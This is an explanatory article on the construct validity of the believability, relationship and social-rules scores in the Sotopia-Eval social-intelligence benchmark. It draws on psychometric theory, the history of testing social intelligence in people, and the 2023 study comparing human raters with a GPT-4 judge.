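# Construct validity of the believability, relationship and social-rules scores in Sotopia-Eval and similar social-intelligence benchmarks

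## What does Sotopia-Eval score, and what would make the scores valid?

Sotopia is a role-play environment for testing the social abilities of large language models. Two players, usually both language models, take on fictional characters, receive private goals and hold a conversation. A rater then reads the conversation and scores each player on seven dimensions, using a scheme called Sotopia-Eval. The dimensions include how believable the player's behaviour was, how the conversation affected the characters' relationship, and whether the player broke any social rules. The rater is usually another language model, called the judge, and sometimes a paid human.

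Researchers have used the scores to rank models, compare models with people and train new models. Whether the scores suit these uses depends on their construct validity, which is how well they measure the qualities they are named after. Validity is hardest to establish for believability, relationship and social rules, because these scores can't be checked against a simple fact, such as whether a seller got $90 for a chair.

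Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) at Carnegie Mellon University built the environment and presented it in *SOTOPIA* as an answer to a weakness in older benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare models. Most earlier tests of social intelligence were static, meaning that a model read a short description of a social situation and answered a question about it. Some were becoming too easy for new models, and none required a model to keep a conversation going with someone who had a different goal.

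### One episode, from the scenario to the scores

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the same paper, illustrates an episode with two friends, William and Mia, who are camping in the wilderness with one blanket when the temperature drops at night. William's private goal is to keep the blanket for himself, and Mia's is to persuade him to share it.

In every Sotopia task, both players know the scenario (here the cold night) but not each other's goals, so Mia does not know that William's instructions are to hold on to the blanket. Each player also receives a character profile with a name, age, occupation, personality traits, moral and personal values, a decision-making style, some public information and a secret. The characters' relationship determines how much of each other's profile the players can see. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything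 except secrets; acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public information; and strangers see nothing.

The players then take turns. On each turn a player can speak, make a gesture such as a smile or a hug, perform a physical action, do nothing, or leave. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns. Zhou and colleagues chose this limit because people could normally finish most of the tasks within it.

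In the example, Mia asks for the blanket, and William replies that he is cold too and needs it more. She suggests sharing it so that both of them would be warmer, but he says he is not comfortable staying that close to her. The episode ends after Mia gives in, puts on more clothes and moves away from him. The published verdict is that Mia did not achieve her goal and that the friendship seems worse.

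A single sentence can affect four scores at once. William's remark about closeness won him the blanket, so it counts in his favour on goal completion. It probably hurt the friendship, which would count against him on relationship. Before scoring him on social rules, a rater has to decide whether the remark was rude or a fair statement about personal space. Its believability depends on whether William's profile describes a blunt man or a gentle one.

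The seven dimensions and their original ranges are as follows.

| Dimension | Range | What the reader considers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion (GOAL) | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability (BEL) | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and fitted the character |
| Knowledge (KNO) | 0 to 10 | Whether the agent gained information that was new and important to it |
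| Relationship (REL) | −5 to 5 | How the episode changed the relationship, including effects on status or reputation |
| Financial and material benefits (FIN) | −5 to 5 | What the agent gained or lost, in the short and the long term |
| Secret (SEC) | −10 to 0 | Whether the agent kept its secrets and hidden intentions |
| Social rules (SOC) | −10 to 0 | Whether the agent broke norms or laws |

All seven scales have eleven whole-number steps, but zero means different things on them. On GOAL it means failure, on REL it means the relationship did not change, and on SOC it is the best possible score, because Zhou and colleagues treat following the rules as a baseline that earns no credit.

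Sotopia-Eval's raters know more than either character did. Zhou and colleagues showed their human raters both characters' complete goals and backgrounds, and reminded them that the characters had only partial knowledge. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that served as judge, worked from the same scoring instructions. It had to restate each agent's goals before rating goal completion and identify what each agent wanted to hide before rating secrecy, which it could hardly do from the dialogue alone. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a later training study, writes the goal score as G = f(τ, g), where τ is the whole episode, g is the agent's private goal and f is the judge. The extra information matters for a score like REL, because a rater who knows that William was told to keep the blanket may take his remark about closeness as an excuse, while Mia can only take it as a remark about her.

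The reader scores each agent separately on each dimension and gives a written reason for each score. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the seven dimension scores, even though their ranges differ.

### The scale of the study and its successors

The 2023 study covered 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Zhou and colleagues drew five suitable pairs of characters for each scenario, such as relatives for a family dinner, which gave 450 tasks. Every pairing of four models then played the tasks. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Llama-2-70b-chat from Meta and MPT-30b-chat from MosaicML. People played only Sotopia-hard, a set of 20 tasks selected because they were difficult for GPT-4. These tasks turned out to be hard for the other models too. The researchers collected 20 conversations between two people and 40 between a person and GPT-4 on this set.

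GPT-4 drafted the characters, relationships and scenarios, which the researchers then checked and corrected by hand. It was also one of the four models tested, and it did the scoring. This overlap doesn't prove that the scores favour GPT-4, but it is a reason to want evidence from another rater before trusting them.

Two later projects trained agents on such scores. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to rate goal completion in practice conversations, then trained a much smaller model, Mistral-7B, on the conversations that rated well. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu and colleagues) used a language model to estimate how much each utterance contributed to the relationship, knowledge and goal scores. It used the average of the three as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's behaviour to increase the reward.

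Newer models have long surpassed the original four, whose ranking is now mostly of historical interest. The rubric is still in use. Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o as judge but kept the same seven dimensions. The original set had 20 hard tasks, but Wang and colleagues report 14 tasks and Yu and colleagues report 14 scenarios. These counts would be consistent if several of the original 20 tasks shared a scenario.

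### Construct validity

No one can directly observe social competence, any more than intelligence, anxiety or proficiency in a language. Psychologists call such hidden attributes constructs, and they worked out long ago how to argue about measurements of them. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term construct validity in 1955. *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the degree to which behaviour on a test reasonably reflects the construct behind it. For instance, counting how often a dinner guest says "thank you" gives an exact number, but showing that the number measures gratitude takes a further argument.

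Samuel Messick, another psychologist, argued in a 1995 paper that researchers validate the inferences drawn from a score rather than the test itself. Xiao and colleagues adopt this view. The thank-you count might support the conclusion that the guest knows the local manners but not the conclusion that the guest is grateful.

So there is no single answer to whether Sotopia-Eval is valid. A REL score of 3 might be good evidence that an agent ended one conversation on better terms with its partner. It is weaker evidence that the underlying model is good at relationships, and weaker still that people would be better off for talking to it. Each of these inferences needs more support than the one before.

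### Reliability

Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings, or ratings by different raters, agree. It is worth checking before we ask what a score measures. If two people overhear the same quarrel and one rates its heat at 3 out of 10 while the other rates it at 8, the scale has a problem however "heat" is defined.

Classical test theory puts this in a short equation. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E, and the reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences:

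reliability = variance of T / variance of X = 1 − (variance of E / variance of X)

Reliability ranges from 0, when all the variation in scores is random error, to 1, when none of it is. If the agents in a study hardly differ in some quality, the variance of T is small, and even modest disagreement among raters will be large by comparison. A score that puts nearly every agent near the top of the scale can therefore be unreliable for telling them apart, even though the raters seldom disagree by much.

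Language-model judges add random error of their own, since many of them can rate the same text differently on two occasions. When Xiao and colleagues tested 16 automatic measures of summary quality, those that relied on language models were less stable from run to run than the others, and some fell below the conventional threshold of 0.9. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the GPT-4 judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero.

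A consistent judge can still make the same error every time. The study of validity is about these systematic errors, which do not cancel out over many episodes as random errors tend to.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

The construct can't be observed directly, so the evidence has to come from how scores relate to other scores. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. For example, if a nurse's colleagues describe her as tactful, an outside observer should also find her tactful when she handles a complaint. In Sotopia, the obvious comparison is between the judge's scores and human raters' scores on the same dimension.

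Unreliable scores limit what that comparison can show. Xiao and colleagues note that the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If human ratings had a reliability of 0.64 and the judge's had 0.81, the highest correlation one could expect would be 0.72, even if both measured exactly the same thing. A moderate correlation may therefore reflect noisy human ratings more than a poor judge.

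The other limit is that GPT-4 and the human raters followed the same instructions, so their agreement shows only that GPT-4 applies the rubric roughly as people do. If the rubric describes the construct badly, both will make the same mistake. Stronger evidence would come from a method that does not use the rubric, such as asking the people who played against GPT-4 whether they would want to deal with the same partner again.

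Discriminant validity, which Xiao and colleagues call divergent validity, is evidence that measures of different constructs do not merely repeat one another. For example, if party guests rated as charming are always rated as honest, and those rated as awkward are always rated as dishonest, the honesty rating adds nothing to the charm rating.

Researchers usually examine both kinds of validity together with a table of correlations, proposed by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske in 1959, in which several methods each measure several traits. Two raters' scores for the same trait should correlate more strongly than one rater's scores for two different traits. If they don't, the rater's general impression or some feature of the method is probably determining the scores.

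Xiao and colleagues built such a table for summaries by 17 systems, which three experts had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each expert's coherence ratings correlated with that expert's own relevance ratings at 0.65 to 0.71. When different experts rated the same quality, either coherence or relevance, their ratings correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, which is not much higher. The experts seem to have rated something close to one quality, even though they had separate definitions for coherence and relevance. An automatic measure that used GPT-4 did worse. Its coherence score correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but at 0.75 with their fluency ratings and also with their relevance ratings.

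These figures come from summaries rather than conversations, and from only 17 systems, so they do not carry over to Sotopia. But the setup is very similar, since one language model reads one text and scores it under several headings. It would therefore be unwise to assume that Sotopia-Eval's seven scores measure seven different things.

A high correlation between SOC and REL could reflect a real link between the two qualities, since a person who breaks a promise will often damage a friendship by doing so. It could also come from a judge that bases both scores on one overall impression. Statistical methods alone will not settle which explanation is right. As Xiao and colleagues point out, such methods can indicate how many constructs a set of scores reflects, but theory is needed to say what those constructs are.

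### Two ways for a score to miss its construct

Sotopia leaves out parts of the construct it is meant to measure, as its designers acknowledge. Its players alternate strictly, although Zhou and colleagues call turn-taking and the timing of responses important aspects of social skill. There are no interruptions and no third parties. The goals fit within a short conversation, so an episode can't show whether an agent keeps its word the following week. Even a judge that read every line perfectly couldn't make up for these gaps.

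A measure can also respond to something other than the construct. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a language exam whose rubric rewards specialist knowledge of a subject, so that a fluent speaker without that knowledge gets a low mark. In Sotopia, an agent's score can also depend on its partner. Zhou and colleagues describe an episode in which two agents try to find out whether they have a mutual friend. Llama-2 kept failing to answer the question, GPT-4 pointed this out and tried to steer the conversation back, and both failed at the task. GPT-4's low score for that episode mostly reflects Llama-2's behavior. Averaging over many partners, as the study did for its main results, evens out the partner's influence in a ranking of models, but the score of a single episode still depends on the partner.

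Llama-2-70b-chat had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on several static benchmarks, yet it scored lower in Sotopia with most partners. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that interaction tests something that static questions miss, and they suspect that GPT-3.5 had more training on human feedback and user conversations. They may well be right, but such training also teaches a smooth and agreeable manner, and a judge that favored that manner would contaminate the scores and produce the same ranking.

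### Three claims that need separate evidence

Anyone who cites a Sotopia-Eval result as a measure of social competence relies on up to three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The most basic claim is that each score measures the quality it is named after. Supporting this claim requires a theory of what believability, relationship quality or respect for social rules consists of, a rubric that covers that quality, and raters who can apply the rubric consistently. A high correlation between GPT-4's scores and human raters' scores helps show only that raters can apply the rubric consistently.

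Reporting the scores separately also implies that they measure different things. Relationship and believability could each be a fair measure of something social, yet correlate so strongly that reporting both is double counting. Testing this requires correlations between dimensions, preferably from more than one kind of rater, and some account of how much the constructs should overlap.

The claim that the mean of the seven scores is meaningful needs separate support, because an average can fail to measure anything meaningful even when the scores behind it are valid and distinct. Supporting the claim requires explaining why a point of secrecy should offset a point of friendship, and why every dimension should count equally in a bargaining scene and in a quarrel between siblings. The developers write on the project's website, Sotopia, that reducing social motives to one score or a "winning rate"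 fails to capture the richness of the interactions, and they offer the seven dimensions as the remedy. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless report the average as an overall score, and Wang and colleagues describe it as reflecting an agent's overall social intelligence.

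## Do the cited theories support these dimensions?

To show that a score measures the quality it is named after, we need an account of what that quality consists of. Zhou and colleagues drew on sociology, psychology and economics for their seven dimensions, and they cite literature for all of them except social rules. The works they cite for believability and relationship deal with simulated characters and human motives, and none of them is a theory of what makes one person more socially able than another.

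### The sources behind the three scores

For believability, Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Joon Sung Park and colleagues on generative agents, which are characters run by a language model. Park and colleagues placed 25 of them in a small simulated town, where the characters remembered events, made plans and talked to one another. The researchers then interviewed the characters and had people rank the answers from different versions of the system.

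Behaviour is believable in this sense if it could pass for that of a real person with the same history. This is a sensible standard for a simulation, but many real people are tactless, and a character who plays one convincingly will offend others. Zhou and colleagues seem to accept that measuring believability is not enough, since they criticise the earlier evaluation for leaving out secrets and social rules.

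For the relationship dimension (REL), Zhou and colleagues cite Abraham Maslow's 1943 theory of motivation and a 2006 paper by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. They take from Maslow the need for connection and belonging. But Maslow treated belonging and esteem as separate basic needs, while REL combines the state of the relationship with status and reputation. For example, a manager who humiliates a colleague in front of the board may impress the board but damage the relationship with the colleague. A rater has to combine these two effects in one score, even though they concern needs that Maslow kept separate.

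In Bénabou and Tirole's mathematical model, people do good deeds partly because they care about the cause, partly for material reward and partly for their reputation. Paying them can backfire, because onlookers can then no longer tell generosity from greed. The model gives some support for including reputation in REL. It is also a reason for caution, since the same generous act can come from very different motives. An agent that flatters a seller to get a discount might earn the same REL score as one that likes the seller.

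Zhou and colleagues describe social rules as covering norms, regulations, institutional arrangements and rituals. They distinguish social norms, such as not speaking loudly in a library, from legal rules, which institutions enforce with punishment. These are standard sociological terms, but they don't connect them to any theory. The closest sources appear elsewhere in the paper. Under financial benefits, they cite a 2017 article on sociological game theory by Tom Burns and colleagues. In the introduction, they cite Erving Goffman's 1959 book on how people present themselves to others to support the point that norms and expectations can conflict.

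SOC is hard to score when social norms conflict. Suppose a friend asks whether her new haircut looks good, and it doesn't. An honest answer breaks a norm of kindness, and a flattering one breaks a norm of honesty. To score either answer, a rater has to decide which norm matters more between friends, and the definition of SOC leaves this to the rater.

### From a need to an ability

Even if Maslow was right that people need to belong, it doesn't follow that an agent with a high REL score is socially competent, because a theory of what people need doesn't provide a way to identify who is good at meeting those needs.

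Inferring the ability from the need requires at least two more premises. One is that the relationship improved because of the agent's skill, not because the partner was unusually easy. The other is that improving the relationship was the right thing to do, which is not true in many situations. A nurse who refuses a patient's demand for more painkillers may handle the conversation very well and still leave the patient angry. Someone who breaks off contact with an abusive relative makes the relationship worse on purpose.

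Zhou and colleagues wanted an environment with "mixed utilities", meaning that people care about several things at once and an evaluation should reflect this. The sources do support the more modest claim that the seven dimensions can be read as a list of outcomes people value, much as a doctor comparing treatments might list pain, mobility and cost. Maslow, Bénabou and Tirole are reasonable sources for such a list.

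But competence would then depend largely on how an agent handles conflicts between the outcomes. Zhou and colleagues note, for example, that leaking a secret often harms the person who leaks it but can also build trust and improve a relationship. An agent that confides in a friend may therefore lose points on SEC and gain them on REL. Whether confiding was wise depends on whether the friend could be trusted, which neither score measures.

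Zhou and colleagues say only that the literature inspired their framework, and they don't present Sotopia-Eval as a psychometric test. This seems a fair defence of how they chose the dimensions, since useful measures have often come before good theories. For example, people built working thermometers long before physicists understood heat.

However, Zhou and colleagues also conclude from the scores that models differ significantly in their social intelligence, which is a claim about ability. This claim may still be true, but because the dimensions are only loosely connected to the cited theories, its support has to come from the rubrics, the raters and the pattern of the scores.

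### Theories that do describe competence

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike defined social intelligence as the ability to understand and manage other people and to act wisely in dealing with them. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, a review of attempts to measure it, note that this definition has a cognitive part, understanding people, and a behavioural part, acting wisely. Most later definitions kept only one of the two. Moss and Hunt defined social intelligence in 1927 as the ability to get along with others, which is quite close to what REL rewards. Wedeck defined it in 1947 as the ability to judge other people's feelings, moods and motives correctly.

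Thorndike also thought that measuring social intelligence required a genuine situation with real people. Sotopia comes closer to this than a written quiz does, although its situations are invented and its partners are usually language models.

In their opening sentence, Zhou and colleagues cite a review, Kihlstrom and Cantor's *Social Intelligence* (2012), to support the idea that balancing complex social goals is part of social intelligence. Kihlstrom and Cantor are sceptical of the analogy with IQ. They prefer to treat social intelligence as the knowledge, both facts and know-how, that a person brings to social life, especially to the tasks that matter most to that person. This view suits Sotopia's private goals, since each agent has its own task, but is much harder to square with ranking models by mean score, because two people can have different social knowledge without either having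 more.

In the 1980s, the communication researchers Brian Spitzberg and William Cupach offered a different account, in which competent communication is both effective and appropriate. It is effective if the speaker achieves their goal, and appropriate if it suits the relationship and the situation. In the camping episode, William's remark about not wanting to be close to Mia was effective, because he kept the blanket, but probably not appropriate. Spitzberg and Cupach also treat competence as a judgement that people form of each other, so Mia's opinion of William would count as evidence.

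The three scores fit these accounts unevenly.

| | Thorndike | Kihlstrom and Cantor | Spitzberg and Cupach |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEL | No clear counterpart | Knowledge of how such a character would behave | No clear counterpart |
| REL | One result of managing people well | Progress on a life task, if the relationship is one | Partial evidence of appropriateness |
| SOC | Part of acting wisely | Use of knowledge about norms | Appropriateness, but only through violations |
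| Not covered by the three | Understanding other people | Knowledge that the agent has but doesn't use | Effectiveness, and the partner's own judgement |

Effectiveness is less of a gap than the table suggests, since GOAL covers it. SOC and REL also have some support from ordinary ideas of social intelligence. Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, list the components that Kosmitzki and John identified in 1993, which include knowing social rules and norms, being warm and caring, and dealing well with people. The list does not include playing an assigned character convincingly, and the nearest item is probably social adaptability.

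Believability is therefore the hardest of the three to justify as part of social competence. It may still be worth scoring as a check on whether the episode is a usable test, because an agent that ignores its character isn't really doing the task.

The most serious omission is understanding other people. Zhou and colleagues write that successful interaction requires understanding others' intentions and beliefs, but none of the seven dimensions scores this directly. KNO comes closest, since it scores whether the agent gained new and important information. But an agent can learn where its partner works without noticing that the partner is upset. It can also reach its goal without understanding its partner at all if the partner is accommodating enough.

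Weis and Süß regard social understanding as the central facet of social intelligence in past research, and their model adds social memory, social perception, social creativity and social knowledge. Social creativity includes thinking of many possible interpretations of a situation or many solutions to it. Zhou and colleagues saw something like it in a road-trip episode, where GPT-4 played a friend who did not want to take a turn at driving and suggested that both friends pull over and rest. Sotopia-Eval has no separate score for social creativity, though a good solution may raise the goal score.

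Sotopia already has most of what a test of understanding would need. Each agent has a written goal that its partner can't see, so a researcher could ask each agent after the episode what it thought its partner wanted and compare the answer with the partner's actual goal. The researcher could then tell whether Mia failed to persuade William because she misread him or because he was determined to keep the blanket. Some other benchmarks start from abilities like understanding what a partner wants, instead of from outcomes.

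### Social intelligence proved hard to measure in people

Psychologists have been trying to measure social intelligence since the 1920s, and their main difficulty has been separating it from general intelligence. In the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, one of the first broad tests, people had to choose the best response to a social problem, remember names and faces, judge statements about human behaviour, name the mental state behind a remark and pick the best ending for a joke. Weis and Süß report that scores correlated at up to 0.70 with verbal academic intelligence. The scores did not agree convincingly with other indicators of social intelligence.

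In 1937 Edward Thorndike's son Robert reviewed these attempts with Saul Stein. They concluded that the test depended so much on handling words and ideas that differences in abstract intelligence obscured differences in social intelligence. Kang and colleagues count their paper among a series of early studies in which social tests correlated only weakly with one another but strongly with academic tests. The tests therefore failed on both convergent and discriminant validity.

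A retrospective in the Association for Psychological Science's *History, Her Story* describes the research from 1920 to the early 1960s as "a largely mindless empirical search" for correlates of an ill-conceived test. By 1960, according to the same article, most serious measurement specialists had dismissed it, including Lee Cronbach, who had helped introduce construct validity five years earlier.

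In 1978, Daniel Keating tested whether social intelligence is separate from academic intelligence, using three verbal tests of social intelligence and three tests of academic intelligence. If social intelligence were a separate ability, the social tests should have correlated more strongly with one another than with the academic tests, but they did not. A factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to rise and fall together, also found no coherent group of social tests. The social tests were no better than the academic tests at predicting how well people functioned socially. Keating concluded that the supposed domain of social intelligence "lacks empirical coherency".

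Martin Ford and Marie Tisak got a more encouraging result in 1983 by having judges rate participants' behavior in an interview, on qualities such as speaking effectively, responding appropriately to questions and using suitable gestures. They also collected reports of social skill from the participants and from others, along with measures of academic intelligence. The social measures correlated more strongly with one another than with the academic ones, and formed a separate factor.

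The social measures explained 18% of the variance in the judges' ratings (a correlation of about 0.42) and the academic tests explained 13% (about 0.36), a modest advantage for the social measures. Kang and colleagues caution that studies like this one often measured academic intelligence with right-or-wrong tests and social intelligence with questionnaires, so the two might have looked like separate abilities only because the methods differed.

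Observing behaviour did not always reveal a distinct social intelligence either. *Interpersonal Competence, Social Intelligence, and General Ability*, a study from the Educational Testing Service, showed college students video scenes of a subordinate talking to a superior. The students replied as the superior and described what was going on. A factor analysis of these and many other scores produced five factors, which the researchers identified as general ability, age, sex, halo and distance from the video screen. None of them was social intelligence. Accuracy in describing the scenes loaded on the general ability factor, and the effectiveness of the replies did not load on any factor.

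### Later studies found some separate abilities

In the 1990s Jeanne Day and her colleagues began to use Campbell and Fiske's design, which measures several traits with several methods. This let them estimate how much of a correlation came from the method. They also decided in advance which abilities to look for, such as social knowledge, social insight and the ability to see a situation in several ways.

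The results were better but still mixed. Kang and colleagues report that, across these studies, different social abilities correlated with one another at 0.30 to 0.63, while social and academic abilities correlated at 0.13 to 0.79. Some social abilities therefore correlated more strongly with academic intelligence than with other social abilities. In a 1995 study by Wong and colleagues, social perception correlated at 0.67 with academic intelligence and at 0.54 with how well people handled a first meeting with someone of the opposite sex.

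Day and her colleagues also tested whether they could merge pairs or groups of social abilities without losing accuracy. The merged version fitted the data better in only one of six comparisons. Models that put every social and academic ability into a single factor never fitted. Kang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence has several parts and that researchers can distinguish it from academic intelligence, but they warn that the field still lacks a theory of what the parts should be. They suspect this is one reason why lists of components kept growing.

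Weis and Süß are somewhat more cautious. They accept that the studies give clear evidence of several dimensions, but note that different methods did not consistently identify the same underlying traits. Murphy (2011), introducing a meta-analysis of later work, also notes that correlations with general intelligence undermined the earlier instruments.

### Implications for Sotopia-Eval

The human studies give no reason to expect BEL, REL and SOC to be independent. Social abilities that researchers could still tell apart often correlated at 0.30 to 0.63, so correlations of this size in Sotopia would be unremarkable. A correlation of 0.9 between two scores would make it much harder to argue that they measured different things.

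The comparison is imperfect because the human figures describe differences between people, while Sotopia researchers can also correlate scores across episodes. A friendly scenario may raise several scores for every agent, and a hostile one may lower them, even if the underlying abilities are only weakly related.

Measurement method is also a problem in Sotopia, but it probably has the opposite effect from the one in Ford and Tisak's study. Using questionnaires for one ability and tests for another can make the two look more distinct than they are. In Sotopia, one judge gives all seven scores, which can make distinct qualities look alike. Having a different judge score each dimension would remove some of this effect, but not all, because every judge would still read the same text.

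General ability is a particular concern because everything in Sotopia, including gestures, is written. Weis and Süß found that verbal tests of social intelligence overlapped most with academic intelligence. They suggest that written descriptions are a poor substitute for real social situations and require much the same thinking as an academic test. A language model that writes well and follows instructions closely might therefore do well in Sotopia without any separate social ability.

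Some of the evidence from people is favourable. Ford and Tisak had more success than Keating partly because they observed people in conversation, and Sotopia also scores behaviour rather than answers to questions. Llama-2 performed poorly against GPT-3.5 on Sotopia despite good results on static benchmarks, which is consistent with Sotopia measuring something those benchmarks don't. But that comparison involves only two models, and Zhou and colleagues tested only four in total. To show that the scores reflect more than general capability, researchers would need results from many models, along with measures of their performance on non-social tasks.

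The theories also suggest how the three scores should correlate. SOC and REL should correlate somewhat, because both partly reflect appropriateness and people tend to resent partners who break the rules. BEL should correlate less with either, since one of its two criteria is fidelity to a character who may be kind or cruel. An agent that plays a spiteful relative well should score high on BEL and low on REL. If judges instead give high BEL scores mainly to pleasant characters, they are probably scoring their general impression of the agent.

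## Do human raters and model judges agree?

The theories behind believability, relationship and social rules leave a lot to the reader's interpretation. If two people read the same conversation and disagree about how it affected a friendship, a model judge has no clear standard to match. So we need to know how well people agree with one another before asking whether a model judge agrees with them.

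The main evidence on these three scores is a 2023 rating study by Zhou and colleagues, which covers all seven Sotopia-Eval dimensions. The judge was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the result is now historical.

### The 2023 rating study

Zhou and colleagues sampled 222 episodes, 180 between two models and 42 with at least one human player. They hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned two to each episode. The raters did not know whether a model or a person had played each character. Rating an episode took 10 to 15 minutes and paid $12.40 an hour.

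The 222 episodes had two players each, which gave 444 performances. The researchers averaged the two raters' scores for each performance and compared the average with GPT-4's score. The raters' instructions included sample ratings, with comments on whether each rating was good or bad. The published prompt for GPT-4 does not include these samples or comments.

Of 235 candidate raters, 43 (about 18%) qualified. Each candidate rated a sample episode, and the researchers rejected those whose scores correlated poorly with the researchers' own, which they treated as the ground truth. Two team members also read the candidates' written reasons to check that they had followed the guidelines.

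Selecting raters who agree with the researchers can raise agreement even if the rubric is vague, because those raters will tend to agree with each other. Suppose half the candidates think William was rude to tell Mia he didn't want to sleep close to her, and the other half think he was entitled to say so. If the researchers think he was rude, more of the first half will pass, and the accepted raters will agree on this question more than the candidates did.

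The researchers also inspected the quarter of each batch with the lowest agreement, and had episodes rated again if the written reasons did not follow the guidelines. Checking only the low-agreement cases biases the measured agreement upward. If two raters decided everything by tossing coins, they would agree half the time, and repeating every disagreement once would raise this to 75%. The real effect was presumably much smaller, since the researchers repeated only the ratings with poor reasons.

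Screening raters makes sense because some online workers click through tasks without reading them, and their ratings would be useless for evaluating the rubric. But the agreement figures then come from carefully chosen raters who had learned the researchers' interpretation of the scales, so they probably overstate how well ordinary readers would agree, especially on what counts as rude.

### How well the human raters agreed

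Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with free-marginal kappa, a statistic that Justus Randolph proposed in 2005. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if raters chose categories at random:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of rating pairs that fall in the same category, and k is the number of categories. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by choosing at random. For their main figures, the researchers merged the eleven steps of each scale into five bins of equal width, so k is 5 and chance agreement is 20%.

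Rearranging the formula gives the agreement rate that κ implies, P = 0.2 + 0.8κ. The table compares this with the agreement rates the researchers reported separately.

| Dimension | Kappa, five bins | Agreement implied by kappa | Reported pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEL | 0.200 | 36% | 78.6% |
| REL | 0.161 | 33% | 94.9% |
| KNO | 0.368 | 49% | 74.6% |
| SEC | 0.950 | 96% | 76.6% |
| SOC | 0.746 | 80% | 81.4% |
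| FIN | 0.714 | 77% | 97.1% |
| GOAL | 0.382 | 51% | 91.6% |
| Mean | 0.503 | 60% | 85.0% |

In the main text, the researchers describe agreement as moderate and cite the mean kappa of 0.503. However, kappa varies widely across the seven dimensions. It is lowest for believability and relationship, while higher values for secret, social rules, and financial and material benefits raise the mean.

With three bins instead of five, the kappa for believability rises to 0.451, so the raters often agreed on whether a performance was poor, middling or good even when they disagreed on the finer grade. The kappa for REL rises only to 0.211, which implies that the raters chose the same third of the scale 47% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

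### Why the social-rules kappa is so high

A kappa of 0.746 suggests that people can recognise a broken social rule fairly reliably. It could also mean that most episodes contained no serious violation and both raters scored them at or near zero.

The human raters' averages support the second reading. Of the three models they scored, Llama-2 did worst on SOC, averaging −0.67 on a scale from −10 to 0. With that average, at most 22% of its scores can be −3 or lower, so at least 78% must lie between −2 and 0, which is roughly the top bin.

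Free-marginal kappa does not correct for this, because it assumes that chance agreement is 20% however often the raters use each bin. If two raters, without reading the episodes, each put a random 90% of agents in the top bin and the rest in the next bin down, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their kappa would be 0.775, slightly higher than that of the real raters.

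Other versions of kappa, such as Cohen's, estimate chance agreement from how often the raters used each category, and would be zero for the imaginary raters. But when violations are rare, careful raters can agree on 95% of cases and still get a low kappa with these versions, which is one reason to prefer Randolph's. It would be more useful to know how often the second rater also found a violation when the first had found one, which can't be worked out from kappa alone.

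For relationship, kappa probably understates agreement because it treats every disagreement as equally serious. If one rater gives a friendship +2 and the other gives it +3, the two scores can fall in different bins and count as much against agreement as −5 and +5 would. If one rater always scored one point higher than the other, their kappa could be poor even though they ranked every episode in the same order. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, would have suited these scales better.

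### The two sets of agreement figures conflict

With five bins, the kappa of 0.161 for REL implies that the raters agreed about 33% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report pairwise agreement of 94.9% in the same table, but that rate of agreement in five bins would give a kappa of (0.949 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.94.

Neither a looser nor a stricter definition of agreement explains all the reported rates. Counting scores a point or two apart as agreeing could explain why the reported rates for REL, BEL and GOAL are well above those implied by kappa. But it doesn't explain SEC, where kappa implies 96% agreement and the reported rate is only 76.6%. A stricter definition, such as an exact match on the eleven-point scale, could explain SEC but would make the REL figure impossible.

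Some of the agreement rates may be in the wrong rows. One would expect the highest agreement on SEC and SOC, where most scores are near zero, but the highest reported rates are for FIN and REL. Misplaced rates can't explain everything, because reordering them wouldn't change the average, and the implied average (60%) also differs from the reported one (85.0%).

The averages still conflict in the conference version, where Zhou and colleagues again report average pairwise agreement of 84.85% and a kappa of 0.503. They say they merged the scale into five steps after calculating the agreement rate. Merging can't turn an exact match into a disagreement, so if 84.85% had meant exact matches, kappa would have been at least 0.81.

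The published information isn't enough to reconcile the two columns. Kappa is safer to use because its definition and number of bins are reported, and the seven values average to the published 0.503. The meaning of the 94.9% figure is unclear, so it is unreliable evidence that people agree about relationships.

### GPT-4 compared with the human raters

The Sotopia paper compares GPT-4's scores with the averaged human scores using Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It reports separate correlations for characters played by models and characters played by people.

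| Dimension | Model-played characters | Human-played characters |
|---|---|---|
| BEL | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| REL | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| SOC | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GOAL, for comparison | 0.71 | 0.78 |

For model-played characters, all three correlations are clearly above zero but lower than the one for goal completion. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variance that the human and model-judge scores have in common, which is about 31% for relationship (REL), 20% for believability (BEL) and 11% for social rules (SOC).

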